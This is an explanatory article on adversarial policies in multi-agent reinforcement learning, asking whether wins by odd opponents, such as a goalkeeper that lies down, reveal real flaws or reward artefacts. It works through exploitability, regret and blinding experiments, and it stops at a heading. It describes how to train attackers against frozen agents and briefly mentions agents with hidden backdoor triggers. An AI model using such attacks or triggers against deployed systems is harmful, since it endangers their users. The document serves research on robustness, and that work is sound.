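# Whether adversarial policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning reflect reward design or real vulnerabilities

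## How an opponent is trained to beat one fixed agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs act in a shared world, as opponents or partners. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained only to make one particular program, whose own training has finished, lose. It need not be good at the game otherwise.

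In a well-known example from *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained a goalkeeper to beat one particular kicker in a penalty shoot-out between two simulated humanoid robots. They left the kicker exactly as its makers had trained it. The new keeper never stands up. It lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the kicker still fails to score, which counts as a win for the keeper under the rules. One can read this as a weakness in the kicker, which fails against an opponent that makes no attempt to block, or as a consequence of the rules, which reward a keeper for every goal not scored, regardless of how it prevented them. The question is which reading is right, both here and in the stranger cases researchers have found since.

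### Agents, rewards and games

The program that acts is the *agent*. At each step, it observes some of the state of the world and picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used to train the robots in the shoot-out, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected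 return.

The standard model for two or more agents is the *Markov game*, in which the next state depends on every agent's actions and each agent has its own reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always exactly the other's loss, as in Go, or in a penalty shoot-out if only who won counts. In a general-sum game, the rewards need not cancel out. For example, two drivers at a junction may both get through or both crash. A cooperative game is the opposite extreme from a zero-sum game, with all the agents sharing one reward.

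Whether a game is zero-sum affects what a defeat can prove. A two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the average result when both sides play perfectly. A perfect policy guarantees at least that average against any opponent, so an agent that averages less than the value has made mistakes. This guarantee does not hold in general-sum games. For example, even the most careful driver cannot prevent every collision with a car that swerves on purpose. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because, they note, even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving.

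### Self-play, and why it looked safe

Many of the agents that researchers have attacked in this way learned by self-play, which means training against copies or past versions of themselves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built the shoot-out and trained its original kickers and keepers. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), they point out that a learner facing its equals always has an opponent of about the right difficulty. To stop one side from pulling so far ahead that the other never recovered, they drew each opponent at random from older saved versions, so a policy trained this way has to keep beating its predecessors.

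It was natural to expect that agents trained by self-play would also be hard to trick. The agent's opponent is a copy of itself that is playing to win, so any weakness the copy finds lowers the agent's reward, and further training should remove it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play will tend to have already found the easy exploits and trained the agent to resist them.

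Fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play that dates from 1951, also has a proven guarantee. In each round, the learner computes the best possible reply to the average of all its earlier policies. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) states that in a two-player zero-sum game this average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium policy in such a game has no weakness for an opponent to exploit.

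The theorem concerns the average over all rounds, not the latest policy, and it requires an exact best reply in every round and no limit on the number of rounds. Practical self-play typically adjusts one network towards whatever has been working and keeps a late version. This can fail in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that starts with rock learns to play paper against a copy of itself, then scissors, then rock again. Whenever training stops, the learner is playing a single move that another move always beats. Rudolph and colleagues describe this failure, but they also argue that ordinary learning methods, when properly tuned, compete well with the algorithms built on the theorem. Wang and colleagues mention an argument that real games such as Go become less circular as skill rises, so that among very strong players, whoever beats the champion is also better than the players the champion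 beats.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *SUB-PLAY* that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium after a finite amount of training, and that some opponent can exploit any policy short of equilibrium. The practical problem is to find that opponent.

### Making the victim part of the world

Suppose the victim has finished training and its makers have frozen it. It still reacts to what it observes, but it no longer learns. Gleave and colleagues write the game as

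$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

where $\alpha$ marks the attacker and $\nu$ the victim. $S$ is the set of states, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each side, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their rewards. The transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both actions.

Now follow one step of play. The game is in state $s$ and the attacker picks an action $a_\alpha$. At the same moment the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ produces an action $a_\nu$, a random draw whose odds depend on $s$ alone. The attacker can influence those odds only by steering the game into one state or another. From the attacker's side, then, the victim is one more source of chance in the world, like the bounce of the ball, and one can fold it into the world's own rules:

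$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Averaging over the victim's possible actions turns the first of these formulas into an ordinary table of odds, with no second player left in it:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

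What remains is a *Markov decision process*, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, and the attacker's task is to find the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises its expected return

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right].$$

The same scheme covers a victim with memory if the state includes that memory. The scheme works because the victim is frozen. If both sides kept learning, $\pi_\nu$ would change during training and $T_\alpha$ would change with it, so the attacker would have to learn in an environment that kept changing.

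Training an attacker against a frozen victim is almost trivial to program. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an online tutorial by Safe RL Team, does it with a short wrapper around the two-player game. The wrapper takes the attacker's action, looks up the victim's action in the current state, passes both to the game, and returns only the attacker's observation and reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the attacker without modification. Ma and colleagues apply the same reduction to teams whose members see only part of the field. They treat the whole opposing team as one frozen joint policy and incorporate it into the attackers' observations, as well as the transitions and rewards.

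The attacker can change what the victim sees only by acting in the shared world. It cannot alter the victim's inputs directly, as in attacks that add invisible noise to an image. Gleave and colleagues compare it to a pedestrian, who can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot rewrite its pixels. Their attacker does not need the victim's network weights, but it does need to play against the victim many times. It has to learn from these games because $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's policy, which the attacker cannot inspect, so even a perfect model of the physics would not be enough to know $T_\alpha$. Wang and colleagues also let their attacker run the victim's network on any Go position, so it can look ahead by simulating the victim's replies. They call the procedure *victim-play*, in contrast to self-play.

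Assuming a frozen victim is mostly realistic for deployed systems. Gleave and colleagues observe that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Ma and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that sells a fleet of drones or legged robots whose policies stay the same for months or years between updates, so one successful attack would threaten every customer.

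### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a name for the perfect solution to the attacker's problem. A *best response* to a policy is a policy that scores as high against it as any policy can:

$$b(\pi_\nu) = \arg\max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu),$$

where $u_\alpha$ is the attacker's expected return. The victim's *exploitability* is the amount by which a best response beats the value of the game, written $v_\alpha^*$ when one measures it from the attacker's side:

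$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_\nu) = u_\alpha(b(\pi_\nu), \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha^*.$$

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ per round. Always playing rock earns $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, and always playing scissors earns $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. Mixing the moves earns a weighted average of these numbers, so always playing paper is the best response. The value of the game is 0 because neither player has an advantage and perfect play is to choose each move a third of the time. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.1 per round.

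In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who realizes that a player always chooses paper can win every round with scissors. A best response to one opponent may lose to others, so an attacker can beat a champion and still lose to a novice. Wang and colleagues look for this circular pattern, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker. If the attacker beat everyone else too, they would hesitate to call it an attack, since it might simply be a better player.

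A computer can find the best response exactly only in small games, because the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit at roughly the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points and where exact calculation is barely feasible. Go has about $10^{170}$. For larger games, the paper uses the reduction described above, freezing the agent and training an opponent against it to approximate the best response. *GARIP* (2026) also trains a fresh opponent against each frozen policy as a proxy for exploitability when exact calculation is infeasible.

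Such an opponent gives only a lower bound. The best response is the maximum over all possible policies, and the trained attacker is just one of them, so it can match the best response but never exceed it:

$$u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \le u_\alpha(b(\pi_\nu), \pi_\nu).$$

Suppose an attacker in the rock-paper-scissors example stops learning too early and settles on playing paper 60% of the time and each of the other moves 20%. It earns $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ per round. This is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is actually 2.5 times as high. Another attacker that always played rock would earn nothing, which might make the victim look flawless. A successful attack therefore shows that the victim has a weakness, barring luck over a finite number of games, but an attack may fail only because the attacker trained too briefly or started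 from a poor initial policy.

Inferring a weakness from a win rate also requires knowing what perfect play would achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, the expected score under perfect play is 0 by symmetry. In a penalty shoot-out, the two roles differ, and nobody knows how often a perfect kicker would score against a perfect keeper. The usual solution is to attack the agent in both roles and add the attackers' scores. Under perfect play, one role's expected score is the negative of the other's, so the unknown values cancel. If only the kicker is attacked, the unknown value remains.

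Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a strong agent from a weak one if a best response always beats both. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play and a program that always resigns. The two are equally exploitable, although the first is much better at chess. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance at how much training the attacker needed.

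### What the attacker's reward counts

The researcher must choose $R_\alpha$, which the formulas don't specify. The simplest choice is a *sparse* reward, which is zero until the end of the episode and then depends on the result. Gleave and colleagues give their attacker a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. A *dense* reward gives the learner feedback at every step, for example for moving forward or staying upright. Researchers call a reward *shaped* when the designer adds terms to steer the learner towards a goal.

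Dense rewards exist because sparse ones can be hopeless to learn from. A humanoid robot that starts by twitching at random will practically never kick a ball past a keeper, and without an occasional success it has nothing to improve on. Bansal and colleagues solved this for their kickers and keepers by blending the two:

$$r_t = w_t\, d_t + (1 - w_t)\, \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, R.$$

Here $d_t$ is the dense reward at step $t$, $R$ is the result of the contest, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ equals 1 at the final step $T$ and 0 before it. The weight $w_t$ falls steadily to zero during training. In a typical run, the dense reward was active for the first 10–15% of training, long enough for the robots to learn to stand and walk. After that, they trained on the contest result alone.

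Even the contest reward included some shaping. The keeper earned 1,000 points for a successful save, plus 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they found that they made the goalkeeping look more realistic. The bonuses were not subtracted from the kicker's reward, so the training reward was not strictly zero-sum, although the rule for deciding the winner was. A keeper that blocks the shot and stays standing earns 2,000 points, while one that lies flat as the ball rolls wide earns 1,000. Under the sparse reward that Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker, both saves earn the same amount.

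*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. One can give every state a score $\Phi$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent then loses on leaving a high-scoring state what it gained on entering it. If the end of the episode scores zero, the discounted total of these added rewards depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Any other kind of bonus may change which policy is best, unless one knows something more about the problem. A bonus for the keeper still standing at the end of the episode is of this other kind, because nothing later cancels it.

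## What would make a win an artefact of the reward

A poorly designed scoring rule, victim's training reward or attacker's reward can produce wins that are weak evidence about the victim's skill. For example, a bonus for staying upright changes which saves a goalkeeper learns to make.

The scoring rule determines who wins. Suppose a chess server stops every game after 40 moves and gives the win to the side with more pieces. A program trained on ordinary chess sacrifices a rook to force checkmate on move 43, but it loses because its opponent survives until move 40 and has more pieces.

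The victim's training reward may differ from the rule used to score its games. Suppose a chess program is trained with a draw counted as −1, the same as a loss, while tournaments count a draw as half a point. The program learns to gamble in level positions, because its reward makes a loss no worse than a draw. An opponent who plays safely and waits for the gambles to fail will beat it repeatedly. These defeats are genuine, and any patient player could inflict them, but they result from the reward rather than from a failure to learn.

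Suppose a researcher tests a self-driving car by training a second car that earns a point for every collision. The second car learns to ram the first while the first is waiting at a red light. This maximises the second car's reward but gives no evidence about how well the first car drives.

Ma and colleagues try to separate the victim's contribution from that of the rules. Their *exploitable ceiling* is the most that any attacker could degrade a victim's performance in a given competition, and they write it as

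$$C = C(\pi_\nu) + C(e),$$

where $C(\pi_\nu)$ comes from the victim's policy and $C(e)$ from the rules of the competition $e$. They go on to define the total, but they give no way to measure the two parts separately. It is also doubtful that the parts always add up. The program on the chess server loses because of its sacrifice and the 40-move rule together. Without either one the loss disappears, so there is no good answer to how much each contributed.

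### Four meanings of "real vulnerability"

Researchers mean at least four different things when they call a weakness real. One is that the victim falls short of the game's value, and exploitability measures this shortfall.

Another is *regret*, which compares the victim with other policies facing the same opponent:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) = \max_{\pi} u_\nu(\pi, \pi_\alpha) - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

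Here $u_\nu$ is the victim's expected return, and the maximum is taken over every policy that could have taken the victim's place. Regret is zero if none of them would have earned a higher return.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for getting through a building and 0 otherwise, and an opponent wants to stop it. Attacker A stands in the corridor waving, and the robot halts even though a side door is open. Attacker B locks every door, so the robot cannot get through.

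| Attacker | Victim's score | Best score any policy could get | Regret | Shortfall from the game's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, waves in the corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, locks every door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding an attacker for the robot's failures does not favour one method over the other, but only attacker A has exposed a weakness that better training could fix.

The last column depends on whether the rules let an opponent lock every door. If they do, no policy can guarantee more than 0, so the value of the game is 0 and the robot does not fall short of it against either attacker. By that standard, even a robot that stops for anyone who waves plays optimally. If the rules forbid locking doors and some route is always open, the value is 1, and attacker A causes a shortfall of 1 with the same behaviour.

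Regret can also be too strict. Against an opponent who always plays rock, perfect play in rock-paper-scissors averages 0, while always playing paper would average 1. The regret is 1, although no opponent can exploit a perfect player at all. In a zero-sum game the two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \ge v_\nu^* - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha),$$

where $v_\nu^*$ is the game's value for the victim, because a perfect policy would have scored at least $v_\nu^*$ against this opponent as well. A victim below the value therefore always has regret, but a victim with regret may not be below the value.

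A third meaning relies on *non-transitivity*, the circular pattern that Wang and colleagues look for, in which the attacker beats the victim but loses to players whom the victim beats. This tests for a specific flaw in the victim's play rather than a general lack of skill. Wang and colleagues also track how much training their attacker needs, to rule out the trivial "attack" of training a copy of the victim for longer. A victim can be weak without showing this cycle, since a player who is poor all round may lose to every better player.

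Finally, someone responsible for a deployed system may care only about opponents it could meet in use. This meaning can conflict with all the others. The car rammed at a red light has zero regret, yet its manufacturer would want to know how often people do that. A Go program that blunders only with its search switched off has a real shortfall, but few of its users will encounter it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) raises the related problem that the situations with the highest regret may be rare, and policies that handle them equally well may differ greatly in common ones.

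### Measuring regret

The contrast between attackers A and B has a counterpart in research on designing training tasks. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had one program build mazes for another to solve. A builder rewarded for the solver's failure does best by making the goal unreachable. They therefore added a second solver and rewarded the builder for the difference between the two solvers' scores. An impossible maze then earns the builder nothing, because both solvers fail, so it has to find mazes that one solver can solve and the other can't.

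Dennis and colleagues trace the two kinds of builder to an older debate about how to decide under ignorance. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the best worst case, while Leonard Savage proposed minimising the worst regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that Savage's rule selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with a gap between the two larger than the spread within either. Wald's rule may not select such a policy, because a single impossible task makes every policy's worst case equally bad.

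The difficulty is the maximum in the definition of regret, since nobody knows the best possible policy in a large game. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, replaced it with a collection of ordinary players. Their victim was TiZero, a team of agents that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of training. The reference players were 48 earlier saved versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. The researchers searched for arrangements of the players and ball from which a reference team did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself:

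$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Regret}} = V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

$V$ is 1 if the team named first scores the next goal, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens; $\pi_R$ is the reference team and $\pi_T$ is TiZero. The best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference team, so apart from noise, the true regret is at least as large as the estimate. The noise matters somewhat, because each estimate averages only four plays and a search for the largest estimates will also pick up lucky ones. Still, the researchers found positions near the opponent's goal where weaker teams outperformed TiZero, and they found that TiZero had trouble with the offside rule and scored accidental own goals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also recommends using regret to test trained models.

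The reference policy can be a handicapped copy of the victim. Gleave and colleagues found that a simulated runner did far better against their attacker when it could not see the attacker. So a policy nearly identical to the victim can beat this attacker.

### The argument from zero-sum games

Many of the best-known attacks took place in games where one side wins and the other loses. For these there is a short argument that a successful attack has found a flaw:

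1. In a zero-sum game, an attacker whose only reward is for winning has the same goal as any ordinary player.
2. Against this attacker, the victim averages less than the game's value.
3. A perfect policy averages at least the value against every opponent.
4. The victim's play is therefore flawed, however odd the attacker looks.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, state the opening premise formally. They call an agent rational if its policy is a best response to at least one policy the other side might play. In a zero-sum game, minimising the victim's return and maximising one's own are the same problem, so an attacker that solves it plays a best response to the victim and is therefore rational. In a cooperative game the two problems differ, and an attacker can hurt its partner only by hurting itself.

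In a zero-sum game, a victim that scores below the game's value has a flaw whatever the attacker was rewarded for, because a perfect policy guarantees at least that value against every opponent. If a researcher rewarded a goalkeeper for lying on its back and the kicker's score fell below the value, the kicker would still have a flaw. A badly chosen reward for the attacker can't create a weakness in the victim, though it may hide one by producing a weak attacker. This holds as long as the researcher judges the match by its result and not by the attacker's reward. An artefact would therefore have to come from the scoring rule or the victim's score.

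Researchers sometimes change how a game is scored after the victim has been trained. In simulated sumo, Bansal and colleagues trained robots under a rule that called the match a tie if one robot fell over before the other touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the robot that fell. Falling over untouched was already as bad for the victim as losing, because Bansal and colleagues gave both players −1,000 for a draw. But an opponent that made the victim fall without contact also received −1,000 in training, whereas under the new rule the attacker won. The training opponents therefore had no incentive to discover this trick, and the victim had little chance to practise against it.

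These rewards also mean the game is not zero-sum, because the two players' totals add up to 0 after a win but −2,000 after a draw. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, say it is common to give both sides the same reward for a draw, and argue that most real two-player games are not exactly zero-sum. They trained an attacker to maximise the difference between its own return and the victim's. In sumo between four-legged robots, this attacker learned to jump out of the ring before touching its opponent, which the rules count as a draw. It won or drew about 88% of its games.

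The rewards explain why the attacker jumped. Under Bansal and colleagues' scheme, an attacker that maximises only its own return gains nothing by jumping, because it gets −1,000 whether it draws or loses. An attacker that maximises the difference between the two returns does gain, because a draw is worth 0 and a loss −2,000. But the jump exposes no clear flaw in the victim. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the value of this symmetric game is 0, which is what the victim scores by drawing. A researcher who counts only the victim's wins would treat that draw the same as a loss.

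Shaped training rewards raise a different problem. In another of Bansal and colleagues' games, a blocker must stop a runner from crossing a line. A blocker that succeeded but ended up on the ground received 0, while one still standing received 1,000. The runner lost 1,000 in both cases. Such rewards do not undermine the argument, which concerns the result of the match, but they make it harder to identify why an agent loses. An agent may play optimally for its training reward and still do worse than the game's value when matches are scored only by wins and losses. The flaw in its play then comes from the training reward, and whoever chose that reward is responsible.

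The argument is hardest to apply when the two sides have different roles. Gleave and colleagues point out that their victims won less often against the attacker than against their training opponents, and conclude that victim and training opponent were not in equilibrium. This is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two was playing badly. Suppose a perfect kicker scores on 60% of penalties against a perfect keeper and on 80% against a mediocre one. Replacing the mediocre keeper with the perfect one lowers the kicker's success rate by 20 percentage points, although the kicker has no flaw. The fall shows only that the old keeper could have done better. To blame the kicker, one needs a reason to believe that perfect play would have scored more. The blinded runner is useful evidence here, but regret alone is not enough, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows.

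In general-sum games, the argument survives only in a weak form. The victim still has a *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi, \pi_\alpha).$$

In any kind of game, a victim that scores below its security level has made mistakes, but that level may be very low. If another car can always force a crash, the security level of driving is the score for a crash, which even a terrible driver achieves. Regret is more informative in such games because it depends on the opponent the victim actually faces. Lauffer and colleagues include an attack based on regret, which looks for partners with whom another agent does well and the victim does badly.

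### Was it already in the textbooks?

Some game theorists did not dispute that these weaknesses were real, but objected that everyone should have expected them. When researchers announced an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, one critic replied that textbooks already cover how simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable policies, and that people had studied better methods for decades.

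This objection supports the view that the attacks reveal flaws, and it has ample precedent. Timbers and colleagues trained agents with a standard learning algorithm on two small games, Liar's Dice and a simplified poker, and calculated their exploitability exactly. Both agents were slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random (1.58 against 1.56 in Liar's Dice, and 4.78 against 4.74 in poker). Wang and colleagues themselves write that KataGo had to have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go.

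They answer the objection by pointing to how large the weakness was and how little it took to find. In theory, a policy short of equilibrium loses something to some opponent, but the loss could be a thousandth of a point per game, and the opponent could be practically impossible to find. But Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 90% of its games against a strong self-taught Go program playing without search, and 65% when the program examined 800 positions per move. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for less than 3% as many steps as the victims. The first attack on KataGo took 0.13% of the computing power used to train the program. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had discovered these weaknesses. They also replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail.

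The reply is convincing on this point. Researchers could have learned from a textbook that a winning opponent existed, but not that a modest training run would find one that won nearly every game.

### The right reward and the wrong opponents

It is tempting to infer that if a victim loses in a ridiculous way, its makers must have rewarded the wrong thing. But an agent with a perfectly correct reward, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, can have the same weakness. Training improves its average result against the opponents it meets:

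$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim D}\left[u_\nu(\pi, \pi')\right],$$

where $D$ is the mixture of opponents in training. Suppose some behaviour turns up in one game in a million and the agent always loses to it. Learning to win all those games would raise its average score by two millionths. Training would hardly register the improvement, and what the network does in such games depends mostly on what it learned for other situations. A tennis player who has only ever faced right-handers may have the same trouble with a left-hander, although the scoring was correct in every match.

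Samvelyan and colleagues describe this as overfitting to familiar opponents, meaning that a team learns to counter the teams it has met instead of learning a strategy that would also work against others. Their football results fit that description but can't establish it, because TiZero's training also used shaped rewards and a hand-designed sequence of tasks. A better test is to change the opponents and keep a plain win-or-loss reward. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its attacker with such a reward, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, though a newly trained attacker could beat the retrained victim. This suggests that the victim originally failed because it lacked practice against such an opponent, since it could learn the right response once it trained against one.

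The two explanations overlap, because rewards also determine which opponents self-play produces. Bansal and colleagues' robots practised against opponents that were rewarded for standing, so they would rarely have faced one that lay down on purpose. Even if the runner's reward for crossing the line were entirely correct, the blocker's reward would still have limited the kinds of opponent the runner trained against.

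Lauffer and colleagues note that self-play in cooperative games steers agents away from each other's weaknesses, because exposing one costs both players reward. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) argues that an agent trained in a game where both sides can gain may have learned to cooperate in ways that an opponent can exploit, so victims trained in zero-sum games should be harder to beat.

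### Why looking strange proves little

When an attacker collapses and still wins, its strange behaviour is not evidence that the game is broken or that the victim is hopeless, because such behaviour is likely under both explanations. A reward only for winning does not encourage an attacker to stand upright or move like a human player. The attacker learns whatever wins, whether that is exploiting a loophole in the rules or a gap in the victim's training. Bansal and colleagues added bonuses for realistic goalkeeping, which suggests that rewarding the result alone does little to produce natural behaviour.

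Acting strangely does not win games by itself either. Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or not at all, and in most of their games these opponents won less than 1% of the time. In the penalty shoot-out, however, they won 30–50% of the time, so a keeper's win there needs more careful interpretation than an opponent's win in the other games.

Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate cases that look alike. Guo and colleagues' sumo robot, which jumps out of the ring, and their attacker in the blocking game both behave absurdly. When the researchers hid the attacker from the runner in the blocking game, the share of games the runner won or drew rose from 26% to 98%, so seeing the attacker had been causing its failures. In the sumo game, the same change raised the victim's rate only from 86% to 87%, because a robot can jump out of the ring whether or not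 its opponent can see it.

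## Simulated robots that win by falling down

Gleave and colleagues trained several attackers, including the goalkeeper that lies on the ground, against robots made by Bansal and colleagues. They attacked eleven victims across four games, then ran further tests to find out why the victims lost.

### The games and the results

The games run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

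Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out in which the keeper must stay near its goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker must stop a runner from crossing a line. Sumo Humans puts two humanoid robots in a round ring, and a robot wins by staying up until the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Researchers still use these games. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that misbehave when they see a hidden trigger, includes You Shall Not Pass and sumo among its tests.

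The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim from different random starting points, kept the best one and measured its win rate over 1,000 games.

The clearest result came from You Shall Not Pass, where the attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the blocker trained alongside the runner. The attacker curls up on the ground and never stands up or touches the runner, but the runner often stumbles and falls. In Kick and Defend, the attackers generally did better than normal keepers. In Sumo Humans, one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle an attacker kneeling in the middle of the ring. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.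 In Sumo Ants, the attackers did poorly.

Safe RL Team repeated the experiments with newly trained attackers and found a similar pattern. Their attackers won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, but failed against every victim in Sumo Ants. In Sumo Humans, the team reports win rates of 70%, 12% and 36% against the three victims. The 70% figure is doubtful because their full results have the same victim winning 37% of its games, which brings the total to more than 100%.

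The attack also depends on the training software. HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*, the code for a later project on You Shall Not Pass, uses the same software library as the original experiments. Its programmers could not reproduce the results with another library, even after searching for better settings. The runner was the same in both cases, so this failure is more evidence about how hard the attacker is to train than about the runner.

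### Wins the keeper gets for nothing

A keeper wins whenever the kicker misses, including when the kicker would have missed anyway, so even random and motionless keepers won often. With Safe RL Team's full results, we can separate a victim's ordinary failures from those the attacker causes. The table shows the percentage of games each victim won.

| Victim | Against its attacker | Against a normal opponent | Against a motionless opponent |
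|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 30.1 | 48.9 | 98.8 |
| Kicker 1 | 38.4 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Kicker 2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 41.4 |
| Kicker 3 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 60.8 |

The attacker facing kicker 2 wins 67% of its games, but a motionless keeper would win 59%, so the attacker's behaviour adds only about 8 percentage points. Most of its wins come from the kicker's poor shooting and a rule that credits the keeper with every miss. Against kicker 3, the attacker adds 43 points. In You Shall Not Pass it adds 69, and the scoring rule alone explains hardly any of its wins, because the runner almost always crosses the line when its opponent does nothing.

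Each of the three keepers trained against a different kicker, yet any given kicker's success rate varies by less than three percentage points depending on which keeper it faces. The kickers therefore seem to share a weakness, which is plausible because they all learned in the same way.

### Blinding the victim

To test whether the attacker was physically obstructing its victim, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker by replacing the part of the victim's input that describes the opponent's joints with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They left the victim's network unchanged. The victim, a runner, then won 99% of its games against the same attacker, up from 14%. The same masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

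So the runner was physically capable of crossing the line, but seeing the attacker stopped it. Its regret against this attacker is at least 0.85 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. In decision theory, an ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having more information, because it can ignore what is irrelevant. The runner has not learned to ignore a blocker that is lying on the ground.

Safe RL Team confirmed the result for the runner, which won 99.4% of its games when blinded. But the three blinded kickers won only 37.5%, 2.3% and 0.4% of games against their own attackers. They also scored on no more than 1% of attempts against a motionless keeper, so this form of blinding had left them barely able to play.

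Safe RL Team attribute the failure to a detail of the setup. In the other games, the victim's input includes positions measured relative to its own body. If those values stay fixed while the kicker runs forward, the kicker sees a keeper that moves along with it. According to Safe RL Team, Gleave and colleagues instead updated the relative position as the victim moved, which kept the imaginary opponent in one place. Safe RL Team thought this unrealistic for someone without inside access to the game. That is a fair objection to blinding as a practical defence, but the stationary version is a better test of what causes the failure, because it removes the attacker's posture without introducing a strange new opponent. The replication therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the original finding for kickers.

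### Why seeing the attacker matters

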